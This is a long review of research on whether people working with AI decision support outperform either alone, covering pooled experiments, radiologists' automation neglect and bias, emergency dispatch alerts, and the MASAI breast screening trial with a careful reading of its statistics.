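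The team compared each hybrid with whichever scored higher in that experiment, the people or the AI. This slightly favours the baseline when the two are about equally good. Suppose both are right 80% of the time in the long run, but small samples of people score 78% in half the experiments and 82% in the other half. If the AI scores 80% each time, the higher score averages 81%, so a hybrid that is right 80% of the time appears to lose a point. This effect is small and disappears when one is far better than the other. The better of the two is also the right baseline for a hospital that has already tested both on its own patients, since the hospital can choose whichever did better.

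The average effect is a poor guide to how any single human-AI hybrid will perform. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a variance of 1.19, or a standard deviation of about 1.1, which is nearly five times the size of the average loss. In 140 of 315 comparisons of accuracy in decision tasks (44%), the hybrid scored higher than both people alone and the AI alone, though some of those results will be luck.

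The average loss is fairly robust. The estimate stays between −0.28 and −0.19 when any one paper, experiment or comparison is left out, and tests showed no sign of publication bias (the tendency of journals to publish favourable results). The same tests did show signs of bias in the comparison with people alone. The team did not correct for it, so the 0.64 estimate from that comparison is probably too high.

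### Where hybrids gained and lost

| Comparisons | Number | g against the better of the two | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People better than AI | 121 | **0.46** | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people | 249 | **−0.54** | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | **−0.27** | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Published in 2020 | 68 | **−0.56** | −0.90 to −0.21 |
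| Published in 2021 | 107 | **−0.47** | −0.76 to −0.18 |
| Published in 2022 | 130 | 0.01 | −0.39 to 0.42 |
| Published in 2023 | 65 | 0.11 | −0.21 to 0.44 |

(Bold figures differ significantly from zero.)

The largest contrast is between experiments where people outperformed the AI and those where the AI outperformed people. Hybrids showed synergy when people were better and a loss when the AI was better, a highly significant difference. Augmentation, the gain over people alone, was larger when the AI was better (0.74) than when people were (0.40). A better AI thus tends to go with a larger improvement on unaided people, but also a larger shortfall from the AI alone. Very roughly, people working with an AI that outperformed them closed a little over half the gap between their own performance and the AI's.

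Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. But much of the pattern may arise because a stronger AI makes fewer errors for people to correct, as in the clinical studies of Campagner and colleagues.

Results also differed by type of task. In a decision task, people choose between options or give a number, while in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text. Decision tasks showed losses and creation tasks showed a gain, and the difference between the two types is significant (p = 0.006). The gain in creation tasks is not significantly different from zero, however, so the experiments do not establish synergy there. Calling a patient back or shutting a valve is a decision task.

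But results varied among decision tasks. The average g was −0.53 for tasks with a yes-or-no answer and 0.11 for those with several categories, though the latter was not significantly different from zero. It was 0.07 for tasks with images and −1.08 for those with purely numerical data. A radiologist deciding whether to recall a woman gives a yes-or-no answer about an image, so the yes-or-no average suggests a substantial loss and the image average suggests almost none. The team analysed each characteristic separately, so the pooled figures can't show which would matter more in this decision.

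Results also improved with the year of publication, and experiments with deep neural networks (−0.02) did better than those with simpler models (−0.59). Both differences are significant, but they may partly overlap if later researchers used more neural networks. Vaccaro and colleagues see the trend only as a possible sign of progress, and we cannot use it to predict how today's AI will perform. Going by the largest contrast in the table, more accurate systems should make synergy harder to achieve, yet hybrids did better in the later years.

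### How far do the results apply to safety decisions?

The number of participants who were experts is unclear. A supplementary table in the preprint lists 235 comparisons with experts and 135 without. It also lists 164 with crowdworkers (people hired online for small paid tasks), which leaves 206 without them. If these counts are right, at least 29 comparisons used crowdworkers who were also experts. The expert counts may be reversed, in which case the share of comparisons with experts is 36% instead of 64%. The p-values in the same rows are also inconsistent with their intervals. The estimated g is −0.23 both with and without experts, so there is no sign that expertise changes the result, but the interval for experts runs from −0.51 to 0.04, so a considerable difference is still possible.

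The experiments were also short and artificial. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined all 74 papers to record how each experiment worked. Participants typically attended one session, had no practice and judged about 30 cases. According to the paper's supplement, all 370 comparisons came from laboratory or online settings, and none gave participants a second task. By contrast, a control-room operator may use the same system for years while watching several other things at once.

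Nearly all the evidence is about AI advice to a person who then decides. Only 2 of the 370 comparisons involved a system that acted unless the person vetoed it, and only 4 involved work that the researchers had divided beforehand. The average g for those 4 was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one of them, in which the AI handled the images where its confidence was higher than the confidence predicted for a person, and people handled the rest. The combination was right 84% of the time, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. That result is encouraging, but the pool has far too few experiments of this kind to judge delegation or triage.

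Every paper also appeared by June 2023, so the experiments couldn't have used the language models that doctors and engineers consult now, and the pooled results can't show how well people perform with those models.

A further objection, from a referee whose report is in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, is that people supervise AI in high-stakes work mainly to prevent rare, serious errors, which average performance doesn't capture. Suppose an AI makes 40 errors in 1,000 decisions, 4 of them disastrous, and a human-AI hybrid makes 50, 1 of them disastrous. The hybrid is less accurate, but it is better if a disaster is more than about 4.3 times as bad as an ordinary error. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and recommended measures that weight errors by how serious they are.

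The referee's argument still depends on people catching the rare errors, and the pooled experiments can't show whether they do. Some estimated accuracy from as few as 15 images, and others from as many as 500. If an AI makes a disastrous error once in 1,000 cases, even a set of 500 images will contain an average of only 0.5 such errors.

### Did people have a chance to learn when to trust the AI?

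Berger and colleagues argue that hybrids had too little chance to succeed in the experiments because participants rarely found out whether they or the AI had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included outcome feedback, in which participants learn the correct answer after judging one or more cases. The team compared synergy with and without this feedback, and looked separately at experiments in which the AI explained its output.

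| | No feedback: g (95% interval) | Feedback: g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Comparisons with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Across all comparisons, synergy was 0.34 higher with feedback, but the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.69, and Berger and colleagues call the evidence tentative. When the AI gave explanations, synergy was 0.60 higher with feedback, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. The data were 21 times as likely under models in which feedback mattered as under those in which it did not. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Vaccaro and colleagues had found that explanations did not help on average (synergy was −0.25 with them and −0.21 without). The re-analysis suggests why: an explanation may sound convincing whether the AI is right or wrong, so people need to see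 outcomes to learn which explanations to believe.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Both estimates with feedback have intervals that include zero, so neither establishes synergy. The 24 comparisons that combined feedback with explanations came from only four papers, on tasks such as sorting beer reviews and predicting whether offenders would reoffend. The analysis also compares experiments with and without feedback when explanations were given. A more direct test of whether explanations help would compare experiments with and without explanations when feedback was given.

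None of the 74 papers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the comparison is between experiments that may differ in many other ways. If researchers who give feedback also tend to choose tasks at which people and AI are about equally good, feedback will appear to help even if it does nothing. Berger and colleagues checked for this by adding the characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same in all 12 models. But such checks can't remove the influence of a characteristic that nobody recorded, or of several acting together.

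The same limit applies to the comparisons between groups of studies in the original meta-analysis. An experiment that randomly assigns people to work with or without the AI can show that the AI changed their results. Pooling such experiments can show that the change is larger in some groups of studies than in others, but it can't show that switching from a yes-or-no task to one with several categories, or adding feedback, would improve a given human-AI combination.

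Three papers for which Berger and colleagues had case-by-case results give more direct support. Participants learned over time to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided the task gave them informative signals about the AI's performance. The pooled figures average early and late cases together, so they could understate how well people do once they have learned this.

This kind of learning is often hard in safety work. Berger and colleagues note that feedback helps learning when it is accurate and prompt, and hinders it when it is noisy or late. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman may find out within weeks that it was a false alarm. If she and the AI both miss a cancer, she may not find out for years, if ever. She could therefore learn a good deal about the AI's false alarms from ordinary practice, but very little about its misses.

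### Pooled studies in health care

Qian (2026), in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, describes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of human-AI teams in health care, where many decisions affect safety. According to Qian, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams outperformed both the clinician and the AI less often than expected. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that AI helped people but that the combination did not reliably beat the better of the two alone. Qian gives no effect sizes, so we can't tell whether the shortfall in medicine is larger or smaller than the −0.23 Vaccaro and colleagues found.

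*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, most of which reported benefits from combining AI with human judgement. The studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. A higher score on test images is good evidence that a doctor reads those images better with the AI, but the benefit to patients also depends on whether the extra findings lead to useful treatment.

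Liu and colleagues also found that simultaneous review, in which clinicians consider the AI's output alongside their own assessment, did better than a sequential hand-off. This counts against the view that experts should commit to an answer first to protect their judgement. One possible reason is that people are reluctant to change an answer they have committed to. In the sequential studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians often kept a wrong answer after seeing a right one from the AI. But those studies had no simultaneous arm, so the order may not have caused the reluctance. A stronger test would randomly assign clinicians to see the AI's answer before or after giving their own, on the same cases.

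## Why do experts gain less than they could from accurate advice?

Clinicians often keep a wrong answer after seeing the right one from an AI, and the pooled results don't explain why. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as new when it partly repeated what they had already seen in the image.

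### An experiment with 227 radiologists

The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford's hospital. For each patient, they gave the probability that various abnormalities were present and said which ones needed treatment or follow-up. Along with each X-ray, the researchers showed them the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), both or neither. Most radiologists assessed each patient once, but 68 assessed the same patients with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how the predictions changed a radiologist's view of the same X-ray.

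The AI, CheXpert, is a 2019 image classifier trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each abnormality and doesn't use the clinical history. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy, saw its output for 50 example patients and had to answer questions about the task correctly.

Many chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so the reference standard was the judgement of five experienced chest specialists from another hospital. They read every case with the clinical history, and an abnormality counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was over 50%. The main results cover two broad abnormalities: cloudy areas in the lungs, and anything unusual about the heart and the centre of the chest.

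The AI did better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking patients with an abnormality above those without one. A formula that combined its predictions with a radiologist's estimates would have done better than 86% of the radiologists, so using both could have improved the ranking.

Without the AI or the clinical history, radiologists' estimates differed from the panel's verdict (scored as 0% or 100%) by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The clinical history reduced this error by 0.9 points. The AI's predictions increased it by 0.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Yet radiologists' estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, so they had not ignored its predictions. They also took about 4% longer with the AI.

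The benefit of the history is uncertain. The panel that set the standard for accuracy had read the same history, so a radiologist who saw it might agree with the panel more often even where the panel was wrong. When Agarwal and colleagues instead judged accuracy against the assessments of other participants who had seen only the X-rays, the benefit disappeared. The result for the AI is more robust. Across six alternative analyses, its effect ranged from 0.6 points less error to 1.9 points more, so none showed a large improvement.

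An average effect near zero can hide gains and losses that cancel out. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when the predicted probability of an abnormality was below 20%, and less accurate when it was near the middle of the scale. The predictions also seemed to help radiologists who had been unsure and to harm the accuracy of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. The evidence for this second pattern is weaker, because radiologists' extreme estimates tend to move back towards the middle when they read the same X-ray again, even without an AI.

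Someone who uses information correctly can't do worse on average with more of it, because she can always ignore it. Radiologists did worse with the AI's predictions when it was unsure, so they were misusing the predictions, not just gaining too little from them.

### Too little weight, and evidence counted twice

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, so the odds of disease are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that appears in 60% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. The shadow is six times as common among the ill, so its likelihood ratio is 6. It appears in 60 ill patients and 90 healthy ones, so a patient with the shadow has a 60/150, or 40%, chance of disease.

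An AI then flags the same image, and its flags also have a likelihood ratio of 6. If the AI detects something independent of the shadow, it flags 36 of the 60 ill patients with a shadow and 9 of the 90 healthy ones, so the chance of disease rises to 36/45, or 80%. If it flags every image that has the shadow, its flag adds no information and the chance stays at 40%. The radiologist can't tell from the flag alone which case applies.

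Overlap can even reverse the meaning of an AI's output. Suppose another AI gives the label "possible disease" to 20% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. By itself, the label is weak evidence of disease, with a likelihood ratio of 2. But when a shadow is due to disease, this AI usually gives a stronger warning. Among patients with the shadow, it gives the "possible disease" label to only 15 of the 60 ill ones, but to 60 of the 90 healthy ones. A radiologist who has seen the shadow should therefore lower her estimate from 40% to 15/75, or 20%. If she treats the label as independent evidence, she will raise it to 57%.

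Agarwal and colleagues describe how radiologists combine the evidence with the equation

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds from own evidence)

Someone who combines evidence perfectly gives full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and their own (d = 1), and uses the AI's likelihood ratio among patients who look like this one. Automation neglect means giving the AI's evidence less weight than one's own, so b is smaller than d. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.87. At that value of b, an AI warning that should multiply the odds by 6 multiplies them by only about 1.6.

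They also compared versions of the equation that did and did not allow for overlap. The version in which radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own was clearly the best fit to the data. The table applies their estimates to the three examples, leaving out the equation's constant term.

| AI's output for a patient with the shadow | Correct estimate | Treated as independent, full weight | Treated as independent, estimated weights |
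|---|---|---|---|
| Flag based on new evidence | 80% | 80% | 53% |
| Flag that repeats the shadow | 40% | 80% | 53% |
| "Possible disease" | 20% | 57% | 46% |

With the estimated weights, the radiologist ends up at 53% whether she should be at 80% or 40%. She gives new evidence too little weight and repeated evidence too much because she doesn't distinguish between them.

Automation neglect alone would make accurate advice less useful but not harmful. A radiologist who gives her own evidence the right weight and moves towards the correct estimate, but not far enough, changes her decision only when the evidence justifies it. Double counting can make accurate advice harmful by pushing her estimate too far or in the wrong direction.

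The gains and losses in the experiment are roughly what this account predicts. In about 25% of readings, radiologists who double count should still benefit from the AI, and their error fell by 11 points. In another 22%, double counting should move them in the wrong direction, and their error rose by 4 points. In the remaining 54%, they should move the right way but perhaps too far, and their error rose by 3 points. Weighted by their frequency, these changes add up to almost exactly zero. (The groups depend partly on the radiologists' unaided estimates, so the pull towards the middle on a second reading may have exaggerated the differences.)

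The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for neglect. The estimates of b and d assume that the radiologists' percentages are accurate, but abnormalities they rate at "20%" may be confirmed more or less often than that. When the researchers corrected the unaided percentages to match the panel's verdicts, the weight on the AI's evidence (b) rose to 0.59 and the weight on the radiologists' own evidence (d) fell to 0.62, making the two almost equal and both too low. The version with double counting still fitted best, although all the versions fitted much worse than before the correction.

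So persuading radiologists to trust the AI more could backfire. In the second example, giving the AI full weight would move the radiologist's estimate from 53% to 80%, when the correct figure is 40%. She would also need to know what the AI's evidence adds to hers, which Byun and Wilder likewise found to be the difficult part. Financial incentives are unlikely to be enough either. Some of the radiologists, chosen at random, could earn a bonus for accuracy, but the bonus made no clear difference to how well they did.

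### Who should read which patients?

If seeing the AI's predictions doesn't help radiologists on average, it may be better to divide the patients between the AI and the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues used only the AI's prediction for each patient to calculate whether the case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They assumed that a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient and the AI's costs nothing. They inferred from the radiologists' follow-up decisions that a false alarm is typically about half as bad as a miss.

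Whether the AI or a radiologist should decide a case depends on the cost of a miss. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI alone should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As the cost rises, radiologists should take over more cases, up to about half, and read most of those without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having unaided radiologists read everything, the most accurate way of dividing the cases reduced errors and saved about $5 per patient.

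This allocation assigned few patients to a radiologist with the AI because that combination was rarely the best choice. When the AI was confident that nothing was wrong, its predictions improved radiologists' decisions, but the AI alone did better still. When it was unsure, radiologists did better than the AI, and seeing its predictions made their decisions worse. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, the best allocation would have assigned far more patients to a radiologist with the AI. The case for having radiologists and the AI work separately therefore depends on radiologists' errors, which better training or a different display might reduce.

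A less drastic option is to use the confidence of both the clinician and the AI to decide when to show the prediction. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's researchers, discussed this in a talk summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues, 2026). He reported a 10-point reduction in error when the clinician was unsure and the AI was confident. Some of that improvement may again come from reading the X-ray a second time.

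The allocation was calculated from past readings, and no radiologist worked under it. Radiologists who knew they were getting only the difficult patients might read X-rays differently. The calculation also considers one abnormality at a time, but a patient may have several, and an X-ray that the AI can assess alone for one may still need a radiologist for another.

Using a panel's verdicts as the correct answers matters here too. The AI beat 78% of radiologists when judged against all the panel's verdicts, but only 61% when the researchers included only cases on which the panel was clear. It beat 43% when they instead took the correct answers from other participants who had seen the clinical history. If the AI is about as good as a typical radiologist, the best allocation would probably send fewer patients to the AI alone.

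CheXpert is also several years old. The same calculation would assign more patients to a more accurate model, so the shares don't apply to current systems. Double counting is more likely to persist, because a newer model will still get much of its evidence from the same X-ray as the radiologist. The use of past patients seems less of a problem for the readings, because the participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally diagnosed those patients.

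### When the advice is wrong

Radiologists who give an AI too little weight on average can still make serious errors by following it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

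| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall, 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The last column applies the reported percentages to the main set of 40. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time, but the inexperienced radiologists scored only about 62% because they also rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions. They showed both automation bias and automation neglect in the same session. The very experienced group was the only one that did better than the suggestions alone, and the difference was slight.

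These figures don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. As Diagnostic Imaging reports, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with readings done without AI, and some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to grade anyway. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI was simulated. The experiment shows how people respond to errors, but the 30% error rate in its main suggestions doesn't indicate how often they would meet errors in practice.

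Experiments that compare readers with and without AI advice suggest that wrong advice changes what they conclude. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans that the AI had marked wrongly, inexperienced readers called the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Each group had only about three readers, so the results for any one group are uncertain.

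Experience offered less protection when the AI missed something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 study in which ten readers judged 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. For the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from 10 cancers detected to between 5 and 6. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, which appears to be an abstract of the same study.

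The readers did better with the AI's false alarms. On healthy women whom it had flagged, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. They may have learned to dismiss its false alarms but trusted it when it flagged nothing. Or they may have recalled fewer women the second time, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity whatever the AI did. Eye-tracking gives the first explanation some support, since readers looked at the missed cancers less intently with the AI than without it, but the difference was small (0.44 fixations per second against 0.47).

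The same change in attention can be useful when the AI is right. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support, and they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. That saves effort if the AI has marked the cancer but is dangerous if the cancer is elsewhere, so the net effect depends on how often the AI misses cancers. In the study that AuntMinnie describes, the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test set, so the net harm could be much smaller in a clinic with a better AI.

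### Do some radiologists gain more than others?

A hospital might hope to give AI support only to the radiologists who benefit from it. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to identify them in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, using data on 140 of the radiologists from the chest X-ray experiment and 15 abnormalities. The AI's effect ranged from increasing one radiologist's error by 1.3 points to reducing another's by 1.4 points, a considerable spread given that their unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

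Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI advice, either separately or together. Unaided accuracy did not predict it either, which is surprising because weaker radiologists would seem to have more to gain.

Many studies could find by mistake that AI helps weaker readers and harms stronger ones. Suppose two equally good radiologists read the same 30 X-rays, and one scores worse than usual through bad luck while the other scores better than usual through good luck. When they read the X-rays again with an AI, their luck will probably be more ordinary, so the lower score will tend to rise and the higher one will tend to fall, even if the AI does nothing. Yu and colleagues found a strong link between lower skill and greater benefit when they measured both on the same patients, but the link was no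 longer significant when they measured skill on one set of patients and benefit on another.

This result may be compatible with the finding of Dratsch and colleagues that experienced radiologists resist wrong suggestions better, because experience could protect against rare, serious AI errors without predicting who gains overall. The chest X-ray AI's error exceeded 80 points in only 371 readings of an abnormality and was below 20 points in 176,130, so even if experience had helped a good deal in those 371 readings, it would hardly have changed a radiologist's average.

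The size of the AI's error was a much better guide to whether the AI would help than anything about the radiologist. When the AI was off by less than 20 points, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80, their error rose by almost 17 points. To find out whether an AI will help a particular radiologist, a hospital would probably have to test her with that AI on its own patients, as Yu and colleagues suggest. The test would have to be large enough to include some serious AI errors.

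### Alerts for emergency dispatchers

Emergency dispatchers have far less time than radiologists to weigh an AI's advice. When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it from the caller's description, send an ambulance and tell the caller how to give chest compressions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested an AI that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and displayed an alert when it detected a likely cardiac arrest. Across about 169,000 calls, the AI recognised 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers.

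In the trial, the system randomly showed each alert to the dispatcher or hid it. Among calls that turned out to be cardiac arrests, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with a visible alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) with a hidden one, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.15). Dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the alert had typically appeared about 20 seconds earlier.

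The trial does not rule out an effect from the alerts. The researchers planned it to detect a 10-point improvement, but dispatchers with hidden alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so the largest possible improvement was 9.5 points. A rough calculation from the trial's figures puts the effect between a loss of 2 points and a gain of 7. Because the trial compared only calls on which the AI had raised an alert, the AI was right about all 654 of these arrests. But it was listening to the same conversation as the dispatchers, and most of its correct alerts were for arrests they would have recognised anyway.

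Dispatchers missed 22 cardiac arrests even though a correct alert was on the screen. They had reason to be sceptical, even if this looks like automation neglect, because about 82% of the alerts in the trial were false. The tool also didn't explain its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so dispatchers had little to help them tell correct alerts from false ones.

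Blomberg and colleagues calculate that if dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests across both groups but sent 1,519 more ambulances, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. Many people would accept this when a life is at stake, provided that enough ambulances remain for other emergencies. But the decision would then depend on a policy about false alarms rather than on each dispatcher's judgement of whether to believe the alert.

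## Does AI support improve results in routine medical care?

In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists working with an AI found 29% more breast cancers than pairs of radiologists without one. They did 44% fewer readings and raised almost no extra false alarms. Nobody yet knows whether this saves lives. *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence that AI helps clinicians spot disease in breast screening and colonoscopy, because researchers have run randomised trials in both. Breast screening programmes have also tried several ways of using AI, which helps to separate the effect of the software from the effect of how clinics use it.

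The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment read images of past patients, so their answers could not help or harm anyone. In a screening programme, a positive reading leads to further tests, and researchers can track which women with a negative result are later found to have cancer.

### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden, and 172 declined to take part. A computer randomly assigned the other 105,934 to AI-supported reading or to the usual double reading without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and the cancers found.

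In the AI group, software called Transpara gave nearly every examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to turn on the marks only after reading the images without them. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

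| | AI support | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | **338** | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | **61,248** | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | **80.5%** | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, a 29% increase (95% interval 9% to 51%). Simply recalling more women can't explain this, because screening in the AI group found 76 more cancers with only 7 more false alarms.

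The gain seemed to grow during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Hernström and colleagues suggest that the gain grew because radiologists were learning to work with the AI and trusting it more. But subtracting the early figures from the final ones gives roughly 7.2 per 1,000 with AI and 4.5 without for the last 26,000 women. Learning to use the AI can't explain why detection fell in the group that didn't have it, so part of the growth is probably chance.

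### The "12% reduction" in interval cancers

An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that a doctor diagnoses before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one. These cancers are often aggressive. MASAI's main purpose was to compare how often they occurred with and without AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without.

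Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported this result as "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", and The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* repeated the figure. It matches the ratio of the two rates, 0.88, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference, which is about 2 fewer interval cancers per 10,000 women screened with AI support, with an interval from 7 fewer to 3 more. If AI support made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 41% of such trials.

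The researchers ran a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is no more than slightly worse than the old one. They decided beforehand to accept AI support if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of 20% or more. The upper end of the confidence interval was an increase of 18%, just inside that limit. This is a sensible test for a method that saves so much scarce labour, because a clinic might adopt it even if it missed as many cancers as before, but the result does not establish that AI support misses fewer.

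Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported "significant decreases" in interval cancers, but the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant. Interval cancers are so rare that even this trial had only 175 of them. A rough calculation suggests that a trial would need more than a million women to have a good chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

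The same caution applies to the figures for dangerous interval cancers. Lund University reports 27% fewer of the aggressive subtypes, based on 43 cases with AI and 59 without. By a rough calculation, the confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.49 to 1.08, so it too is consistent with no difference. There were also fewer invasive and large interval cancers with AI, which is encouraging, but these groups overlap, so they aren't separate evidence.

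### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it depends mainly on the extra cancers found at screening. The trial's sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5% with AI

262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8% without

If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Sensitivity calculated this way rises with every extra cancer found, including any that would never have caused symptoms. Doctors call the detection of such cancers overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment, including surgery.

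Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in that group overall (420 versus 355). Women were assigned to the groups at random, and the groups were almost equal in size, so about the same number of women in each should have had a tumour. Apart from any difference due to chance, the 65 extra cancers would otherwise have been found later, perhaps at the next screening, or never. Following both groups through later screening rounds would help to distinguish these possibilities. If AI support led to earlier detection, fewer cancers should remain to be found in the AI group.

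Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. The AI group had 58 more small invasive tumours (up to 20 mm) and 46 more that had not reached the lymph nodes, as expected with earlier detection. It also had 16 aggressive triple-negative cancers, compared with 6 in the other group. None of the extra in situ cancers was of the lowest grade, which is the most likely to be overdiagnosed.

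Hernström and colleagues conclude that the AI mostly helped to find cancers that matter. Their data make this less certain, because 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the slowest-growing kind. Some of those would have become dangerous in time, but perhaps not all.

The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Kristina Lång, who led it, told The Straits Times that researchers use interval cancers as a substitute because deaths take so long to evaluate. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun using AI support, according to Lund University.

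### What the trial could not separate

MASAI compared two complete screening procedures. In the AI group, usually one radiologist read each mammogram instead of two, but that radiologist saw a risk score and, for the higher scores, marks on the image. The trial can show that the AI procedure as a whole found more cancers, but not how much each part contributed.

The Transpara trial had no arm in which the AI read alone, so its result shows augmentation, but we don't know whether it also shows synergy. In the Stockholm study, a different AI system as sole first reader found almost as many cancers as two radiologists, but Transpara might have done better or worse.

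MASAI also had no arm in which one radiologist read without AI, so we can't tell how many cancers a clinic would miss by dropping the second reader, or how many of those the AI would catch. AI-STREAM, a Korean study, partly answers this because Korea's programme uses only one reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that cancer detection in that study was 5.70 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.01 without, an increase of 13.8%, with no significant change in recalls. A single reader seems to detect more cancers with AI, although the size of the gain may differ with Swedish radiologists and different software.

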